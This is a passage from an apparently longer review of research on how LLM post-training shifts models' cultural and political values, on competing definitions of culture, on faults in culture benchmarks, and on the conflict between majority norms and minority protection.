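They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no" drift with standard datasets, but SimPO training on UltraFeedback raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had, and support on climate change by 0.27. With the standard datasets, supervised fine-tuning produced the largest and fastest change on immigration, but its effect was not always larger than that of later training.

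They attribute the smaller effect to the better and worse answers in these datasets, which usually take the same side and differ in style. To test this, they generated answers on opposite sides for 9,453 prompts and rewarded one side. DPO then raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred, but moved the model only partway toward opposing it when the opposing answers were preferred. SimPO raised support by 0.15, and PPO hardly changed it.

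None of this compares a model with any culture. A shift towards neutrality is also hard to interpret, because a model that learns to generate "people disagree about immigration" may have lost a stance or only stopped generating it.

### Five routes through post-training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the data more tightly. They used three pairs of American groups: Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they took Pew questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides, and built 11 training sets in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

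If a model gives the first group's answer to *n*₁ questions and the second group's to *n*₂, its agreement score is

agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

A model trained on 70% Democratic answers would score 0.7 if it reproduced the mixture. If it scores 0.9, it has amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through five routes. All began with supervised fine-tuning, and some added DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO has a model write several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. The table gives the amplification in percentage points, averaged over the models and pairs of groups:

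| Route | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Much of the amplification comes from counting only a model's most likely answer. If 70% of the examples give one answer to a question, a model that always gives its most likely answer will give that one every time. Liu and colleagues still found amplification when they used the full probabilities, but it was smaller, especially after supervised fine-tuning alone. When a chatbot gives people its most likely answer, a minority's opinions can be almost absent from the answers even if they make up 30% of the data.

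They also tested whether further training could undo a preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture could always undo it. DPO on a balanced mixture left a model close to where it had started, and training that combined DPO and GRPO sometimes could not restore balance with any mixture. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference optimisation tends to preserve what a model learned during supervised fine-tuning.

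Another experiment suggests that counting cultural tags can miss values that training data passes on. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer school mathematics problems and other ordinary tasks, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' preferences, although the training contained no opinion questions. OpenThoughts has almost no cultural content according to the tags, but it could still pass on values if models wrote its answers.

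### An earlier warning about fine-tuning

Values can also shift for reasons largely unrelated to what the new text says. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, trained the multilingual model mT5 on extra sentences from the Bible, the Quran, Wikipedia and the news, and asked it WVS questions in the 13 languages that Arora and colleagues had used. After only 2,000 sentences, between 7% and 43% of the answers had flipped, depending on the text and the languages. The amount of text mattered more than its source or language.

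Only 14% of the flips in the model's answers were unique to one training language, so mostly the same answers changed whether the model was trained on Farsi or Russian. When Choenni and colleagues traced the flips back to the sentences that most influenced them, fewer than 5% of these sentences were translations of each other across training languages. They suspect the sentences' meaning was not the main cause. Perhaps many of the answers were close to a tie, and almost any further training would have changed them.

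### Absent, lost or not expressed

In principle, three tests could separate the explanations for a group's missing values:

| Explanation | Before post-training, asked to answer as the group | Finished model, asked to answer as the group | Finished model, no group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Poor match | Poor match | Poor match |
| Lost in post-training | Good match | Poor match | Poor match |
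| Present but not expressed | Good match | Good match | Poor match |

Most tests of chatbots cover only the last column or the last two. These tests can reveal values that are present but not expressed, as with GPT-4o, which moved close to Jordan once the prompt named the country. When naming a country does not help, a test of the finished chatbot cannot show whether the model never learned the values, learned them and then lost them, or was given a bad prompt.

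It is hard to measure a model's values before post-training. At that stage, the three models in Liu and colleagues' study chose the first option for at least 95% of the questions, so the team did not treat these answers as values. Their experiment therefore shows what post-training adds but not what it removes. Bhatia and colleagues got usable answers by letting models write freely, but they left the effects of pre-training for later work.

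Two other studies come closer to separating the explanations. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on situations where a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. Post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more willing to allow the preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norm. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models towards one end of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualism, then measured their default position and how well they could still adopt the opposite one when told to. It describes a change in the default and a loss of that ability, which would mean that training removed a capability and did not just stop the models from using it. But the training was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary post-training may do less damage.

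The audit found plenty of cultural content in the pre-training text, so its figures are not good evidence for its subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". Values could still be scarce, because most of that content is knowledge or general references. The figures also don't show that models lose cultural knowledge in later training, because training a model on mathematics does not necessarily make it forget what it learned about a country.

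CulturaX and Dolci also come from different projects. The Allen Institute made Dolci for its Olmo 3 models, which it pre-trained on a collection other than CulturaX. Since the institute publishes the data and the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, researchers could count the statements about a group's values in the pre-training text, then test the same model before and after each training stage. Outsiders cannot do this for the chatbots most people use.

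## Proposed definitions of culture, and whether one is needed

The native speakers who checked the tags on Cohere's training data often disagreed about whether a prompt was cultural. Social scientists have argued for over a century about what culture is, and still have no agreed definition. AI researchers have proposed several of their own, and each would change a test's questions or scoring. Others think a single definition is unattainable, and that a study need only state what it uses as a proxy for culture.

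### Thick and thin description

Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that the word "culture" first referred to the way of life of a particular people, and now also covers values, practices, norms, symbols and tools. Some scholars apply it to all collective human experience, while others consider the concept unmeasurable or incoherent. Zhou and colleagues add that some anthropologists have given up the concept because it makes groups look more uniform and more foreign than they are.

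Part of the difficulty is that culture includes what actions mean, which is hard to observe. The best-known account of this is *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Geertz borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. A thin description reports only the movement, whereas a thick description explains what it meant to the people involved. Geertz saw culture as the "webs of significance" people have spun, and thought studying it meant interpreting those webs, not looking for laws through experiments.

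By this standard, most tests of language models are thin. If a Jordanian woman tells a World Values Survey interviewer that divorce is never justifiable, she may be expressing a religious conviction, thinking of her sister's marriage, or giving the answer she thinks the interviewer wants. A model can match her answer without learning anything about her reasons. In a passage that appears on the blog Cultural Studies Now (2017), Geertz writes that cultural analysis is never complete, and that one way to escape this incompleteness is by turning culture "into traits and counting it".

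But counting traits makes comparison possible. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that anthropologists write thick descriptions after immersing themselves in small communities, while researchers who compare whole societies rely on "thinner" evidence such as surveys. Nobody could do fieldwork on 19 moral topics in 55 countries. Two anthropologists may also interpret the same wink differently. AI researchers therefore have to work out how much meaning they can add to a test and still compare the results.

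### Common ground, aboutness and values

Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, start from the broad definition of culture as a group's way of life, then list four ways in which it affects language. One is form and style. An offer of help can be an imperative in Polish, for example, but would sound rude as one in English. The other three concern content:

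- **Common ground** is the knowledge and concepts that members of a group take for granted. Danish has the word "kop", and a translator into English has to decide whether a given one is a cup or a mug.
- **Aboutness** is what people care to talk about. Researchers often use beer reviews to test whether a program can detect opinions, but these mean little where nobody drinks beer.
- **Objectives and values** are what people strive for, including what they want from technology. Developers often aim for fluent translations, while users may care more about being able to understand them.

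In a test designed around common ground, native speakers would choose the contents. Native speakers chose the concepts for MaRVL, a dataset of images and captions. About a quarter of the concepts from a sample of non-Western cultures had no match in WordNet, a large database of English words, so a test translated from English would have missed them.

Aboutness is harder to test because there are no right answers. A researcher would have to compare the subjects that appear in a model's output with the ones local people bring up.

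The framework gives more guidance on what to test than on which people to count as a group. Hershcovich and colleagues stress that one language can contain many cultures and that one culture can span several languages, as in the Nordic countries, but they offer no rule for drawing boundaries between cultures.

### Culture as something people do

Zhou and colleagues take their theory from sociocultural linguistics, which holds that people create culture as they interact. One of their examples is an exchange between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at, and Patricia tells her not to speak Spanish because hers isn't good enough. Lupe uses Spanish to assert that she is Mexican, and Patricia disputes that claim. In doing so, both reinforce the idea that speaking Spanish is part of being Mexican.

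A list of facts about Mexican culture would not capture this. A test could instead give a model the exchange, with some background, and ask what each girl is claiming. Zhou and colleagues also suggest studying online threads in which people enforce or challenge a norm. The background is essential because the same behaviour can mean different things. When Asian American students put on a "foreign" way of speaking, they may be adapting to their immigrant parents or making fun of someone at school.

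The theory also leads them to criticise datasets of statements such as "In group X, belief Y is widely accepted", which researchers often collect from the web. They argue that a model can learn only stereotypes from these, for the following reasons:

1. Some habits are evidence of belonging to a group. An American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" may well come from the Midwest.
2. Once people notice the habit, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a belief about Midwesterners, which can spread and persist whatever Midwesterners actually say.
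3. Web discussions of a culture consist of such beliefs, so a dataset built from them records how the writers see the group.
4. The dataset therefore leaves out habits that nobody comments on and can preserve beliefs that no longer fit. The usual image of an "authentic" Pittsburgher comes from the city's industrial past, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

The argument is convincing about this kind of dataset, but Zhou and colleagues use "stereotype" in a technical sense. They take it from the linguist William Labov, who used it for features of speech that people talk about. A stereotype in this sense can be true. For example, foreigners may well write that Nigerians disapprove of homosexuality, and Pew's survey supports this.

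The argument also doesn't cover everything a model learns from. Survey respondents state their own views, and an Indonesian family planning a wedding online reveals a lot about Indonesian weddings without writing "In Indonesia". This is a reason to check statements about a group against what its members do or say about themselves, not just against more statements of the same kind.

Zhou and colleagues think truly culturally competent systems are a long way off. For now, they recommend aiming for localization, the software industry's term for adapting a product to a particular market. A developer would name the product and its users, then test whether it works for them. A recipe app might need to suggest local substitutes for ingredients, and a shopping agent must not buy food that its user's religion forbids. For a medical chatbot, how well patients understand medical information may matter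 more than their nationality.

Localization avoids the need for a general definition of culture and makes omissions easier to see. Developers who offer a website in a single version of Spanish have chosen one variety over the others, and Zhou and colleagues would prefer them to be open about that. But localization suits a recipe app better than a general chatbot, which people in many countries use for recipes, funeral speeches and marriage advice. Developers can test some of these uses, but Khan and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect good results on those to carry over to the rest.

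### What is wrong with existing benchmarks

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* sorts 20 benchmarks by whether they treat culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics or bias, the same four labels that Sahu and colleagues used for training data. Most of the prominent ones treat it as facts to recall or attitudes to match. The reviewers then look for six faults. Their chart has 21 rows, although the text refers to 20 benchmarks:

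| Fault | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|
| The data come from platforms with mostly Western, urban users | 20 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Survey scales or yes/no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Countries stand for cultures | 6 |
| The majority answer counts as correct | 6 |
| The questions lack social or historical context | 4 |

The counts are rough and probably too low. The reviewers do not mark NormAd for treating countries as cultures, although it tests etiquette separately for each of 75 countries. Their text criticises the BBQ benchmark for lacking historical context, but their chart does not mark it for this. They also chose the benchmarks by hand, so the counts do not measure how common each fault is in the field.

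Treating the majority answer as correct is the fault with the clearest effect on scores. Suppose 60% of a group find some behaviour acceptable and 40% do not. A model that always answers "acceptable" scores 100%, while one that gives the two answers in the same proportions as the group scores 60%. If the test compared proportions, the first model would be off by 40 percentage points and the second would be exactly right. The most useful answer, that opinion is divided about 60 to 40, may not be among the options.

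*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* recommends keeping disagreements and annotators' reasons in the data, having social scientists help lead the work from the start, and letting communities identify which disputes matter. These changes would make benchmarks slower and more expensive to build, and harder to summarise in one score.

### Google's working definition

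Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, deliberately sidestep the academic debate. Their team at Google divides culture into what people produce (such as food, clothes and art), how they behave (such as rituals and festivals), and what they know and value. They define cultural intelligence as a set of abilities, which they illustrate with sample questions:

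| Ability | Sample question | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | How should I address a professor? | Recognises that the answer depends on culture, unlike the area of a circle |
| Scoping | Is it polite to finish all the food on your plate? | Recognises that the answer depends on the place |
| Knowledge | What is a New Year's Eve tradition in Indonesia? | Gives a real one, without confusing Indonesia with its neighbours |
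| Diversity | What is a typical breakfast in India? | Describes both northern and southern breakfasts |
| Application | Was it acceptable for a guest in Brazil to leave food? | Applies the local norm to the situation |

Scoping would change existing tests the most. When CultureLens prompts named no country, the models' advice leaned towards American customs. Under Google's definition, the models should have asked which country the user meant or explained how the answer varies by country. Defaulting to American customs would count as a mistake even if the advice were accurate for the United States.

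As a definition of culture, however, it excludes very little, since almost anything human is something people make, do or think. Dev and colleagues built their list of topics partly from existing benchmarks and expanded it with a language model, so the list may have some of the same gaps. They report no results for any model.

One of their own ideal answers shows the risk of stereotyping. A model asked how to disagree with a boss should find out where the user is, then recommend open debate to someone Dutch and a private or indirect approach to someone Japanese. Zhou and colleagues warn about this kind of statement. A model that passed the test would give bad advice to a Dutch employee whose boss is easily offended.

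### Asking people what culture means

Another Google team asked the public. van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries. When people described culture in their own words, they usually mentioned language, traditions, beliefs and art. They also chose the three social identities, out of 19, that they considered most important to culture. These are the percentages for five of the identities:

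| | All 13 countries | Nigeria | Indonesia | Italy | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion or tradition | 48 | 60 | 68 | 32 | 32 | 40 |
| Family | 39 | 42 | 18 | 44 | 40 | 48 |
| Nationality | 36 | 27 | 42 | 30 | 31 | 34 |
| Ethnicity or tribe | 34 | 70 | 74 | 12 | 33 | 33 |
| Education | 29 | 13 | 11 | 60 | 32 | 15 |

The results are a problem for studies that use country as a proxy for culture. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality. A test based on these answers would compare Igbo and Yoruba speakers, or Christians and Muslims, before averaging over Nigeria. Van Liemt and colleagues still group their own results by country, and acknowledge that this can erase minorities.

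The Italian figure for education may reflect the word itself. In Italian, "cultura" also means learning, so many respondents were probably thinking of what makes a person cultured. A definition taken from the public therefore depends on what the word means in each language, and also on who is surveyed. In Nigeria, the survey was online and in English, and by its own breakdown every respondent was under 35.

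Between 23% and 43% of respondents in each country said AI should never represent some aspects of their culture. Their examples included prayers, sacred objects and massacres. A test based on these answers would sometimes reward a model for declining to answer, which an ordinary knowledge test would count as a failure. But people in the same country gave different examples, and a believer who wants help understanding a prayer might resent the refusal.

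*Cultural Authenticity* comes close to testing aboutness, one of the survey's open questions. It compares what people in nine countries consider most important in their culture with what Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku mention in 425 descriptions of each country. For GPT-4o and Claude, but not Gemini, the match was worse for countries culturally further from the United States. The three models' errors were also highly correlated (above 0.97).

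Buildings and places made up 45% of what people mentioned, while values, norms and beliefs made up only 7%. The wording surely contributed to this, since people were asked about "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes". The results were very different when people in the same survey chose from a list of identities.

The scoring may also explain some of the models' shared errors. The study sorts what a description mentions into 11 subjects and counts each subject at most once. If a long description mentions all 11, each gets a share of 9%. Models that write long descriptions therefore can't come close to 45% for buildings, however strongly they associate the culture with buildings.

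### Is it enough to name the proxy?

Adilazuarda and colleagues consider a single definition virtually impossible and ask researchers only to state their proxies for culture. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) give a reason to doubt that a single definition is possible. They call culture a "fuzzy" concept whose meaning changes with the situation, and compare it to a fractal, which shows new detail at every scale. They recommend choosing a specific context for each purpose, as social scientists do, instead of representing a culture as a whole.

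But Orlowski and colleagues think proxies are inadequate. They want "thick outputs", which reflect what something means to the user, and they argue that whether a model fits a culture can only be judged in individual conversations. Their approach would replace most benchmark scores with user feedback and observation of real use.

The best argument for relying on named proxies is that they make claims precise. Anyone can check the claim that GPT-4o's answers to ten survey questions are far from the Jordanian average, and a definition of culture would not make it clearer. Researchers who wait for an agreed definition may also never get one, and people will use the models in the meantime.

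One test of this position is whether two studies that name different proxies can contradict each other. A good score on Indonesians' survey answers in one study doesn't contradict a poor score on Indonesian food in the other, unless both studies make claims about Indonesian culture as a whole.

Two studies that use the same proxy for culture can conflict, as two did over how closely GPT-4o matches the World Values Survey. Studies that use different proxies are not evidence for or against each other unless someone claims that the proxies are connected, for example that people's answers about values predict what they consider right in a particular situation. Without such a claim, the field could collect hundreds of results and still not learn whether models represent any culture well.

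*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* tests that claim on more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They filled in a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, then ranked the values that mattered in concrete situations. When two values differed in importance in a situation, the person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted the more important one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true connection may be somewhat stronger, because a language model translated people's choices into the ten values and probably made some mistakes.

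The order of values also changed with the subject. On average, conformity mattered more than self-direction in questions about law and rights, but much less in questions about personal life choices. Two studies could therefore both name "values in Singapore" as their proxy and correctly reach opposite conclusions about which of the two matters more.

For a claim about survey answers, researchers only have to name the proxy. For a claim about culture, they also have to say what else the result is supposed to predict, and for whom, so that another study could show the claim to be wrong. They don't need a definition of culture that every anthropologist would accept.

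### When the majority's norms harm a minority

Defining culture by majority answers also creates a moral problem. If an inclusive model is one whose default answers match the majority's, then its default answer for Nigeria is that homosexuality is wrong. A gay Nigerian who asked such a chatbot for advice would get the same judgment he gets from most people around him.

Hershcovich and colleagues recognise this conflict. They want technology to respect each culture's values but also to reduce unfair attitudes within that culture, which they call an "impossible position". They warn against both imposing one culture's values on another and leaving vulnerable groups unprotected.

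Researchers' discussion of bias shows that they already refuse to reproduce some majority attitudes. Models learn sexism from text because the societies that produced the text are sexist, yet researchers treat this as a fault to correct, not as faithful representation. If they correct prejudice in English but preserve it in other languages for the sake of inclusion, they give women and minorities who speak those languages less protection.

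Hershcovich and colleagues mainly suggest working with members of the culture, who can best judge which parts of it outsiders may challenge. This would help prevent ignorant interference, but members disagree with each other, and the easiest ones to consult may be the most powerful. For example, van Liemt and colleagues suggest asking local religious scholars to help evaluate how models handle sacred texts. Scholars are a sensible choice for that task but may be a poor one for deciding how a chatbot should treat people who leave the religion.

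Dev and colleagues would leave the decision to developers. They point out that communities keep challenging their own norms, and that a test which rewards agreement with the dominant ones could reinforce oppression. If the norms are written down, developers can follow the desirable ones and override the harmful ones. A company in California would then decide which Nigerian norms are harmful. But a company that trains a chatbot influences its default answers anyway, and publishing the list of norms would at least allow Nigerians to object.

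Majority norms can also change, and people can misjudge what those around them think. A model that reproduced the view of divorce most Kenyans held in 2013 would now express a minority view. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* asked participants separately for their own values and for what they believed their community expected, and the two sets of answers differed. When language models simulated members of these communities, the models' answers were usually closer to the perceived expectations. A model could therefore help a norm persist by repeating it after many people have privately stopped believing in it.

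### Describing a norm without adopting it

Much of the conflict goes away if a model describes a norm without adopting it. A teacher in Nigeria needs to know how parents will react to a lesson on homosexuality, whatever anyone thinks of the norm. A model that withheld this information would be less useful and possibly dangerous.

Tests could also separate describing a culture's values from giving advice. Testers could ask a model what share of Nigerians consider homosexuality wrong, then ask it for advice on supporting a gay pupil. The survey would provide the correct answer to the first question but not the second. Ramezani and Xu's sentence completions do not clearly separate the two. A good description should also include the survey's date and the size of the minority who disagree, since "Nigerians believe" leaves out the people most likely to need help.

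Even with this separation, the model still needs a default, because advice involves more than description. If a gay student asks whether to tell his parents, the model should explain the risks where he lives, but it still has to weigh his safety, his honesty and his relationship with his family. An AI agent that moderates comments on a Nigerian website has to either delete an insult or leave it up.

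Following local customs, such as when to open a gift or whether to take off one's shoes, is usually harmless and polite. But majority support is not a good enough reason for a model to endorse a norm that restricts what some members of a group may do or be. Many norms, such as letting parents choose whom one marries, fall between these cases. Developers would have to make a moral judgment about those even if they had a better definition of culture.
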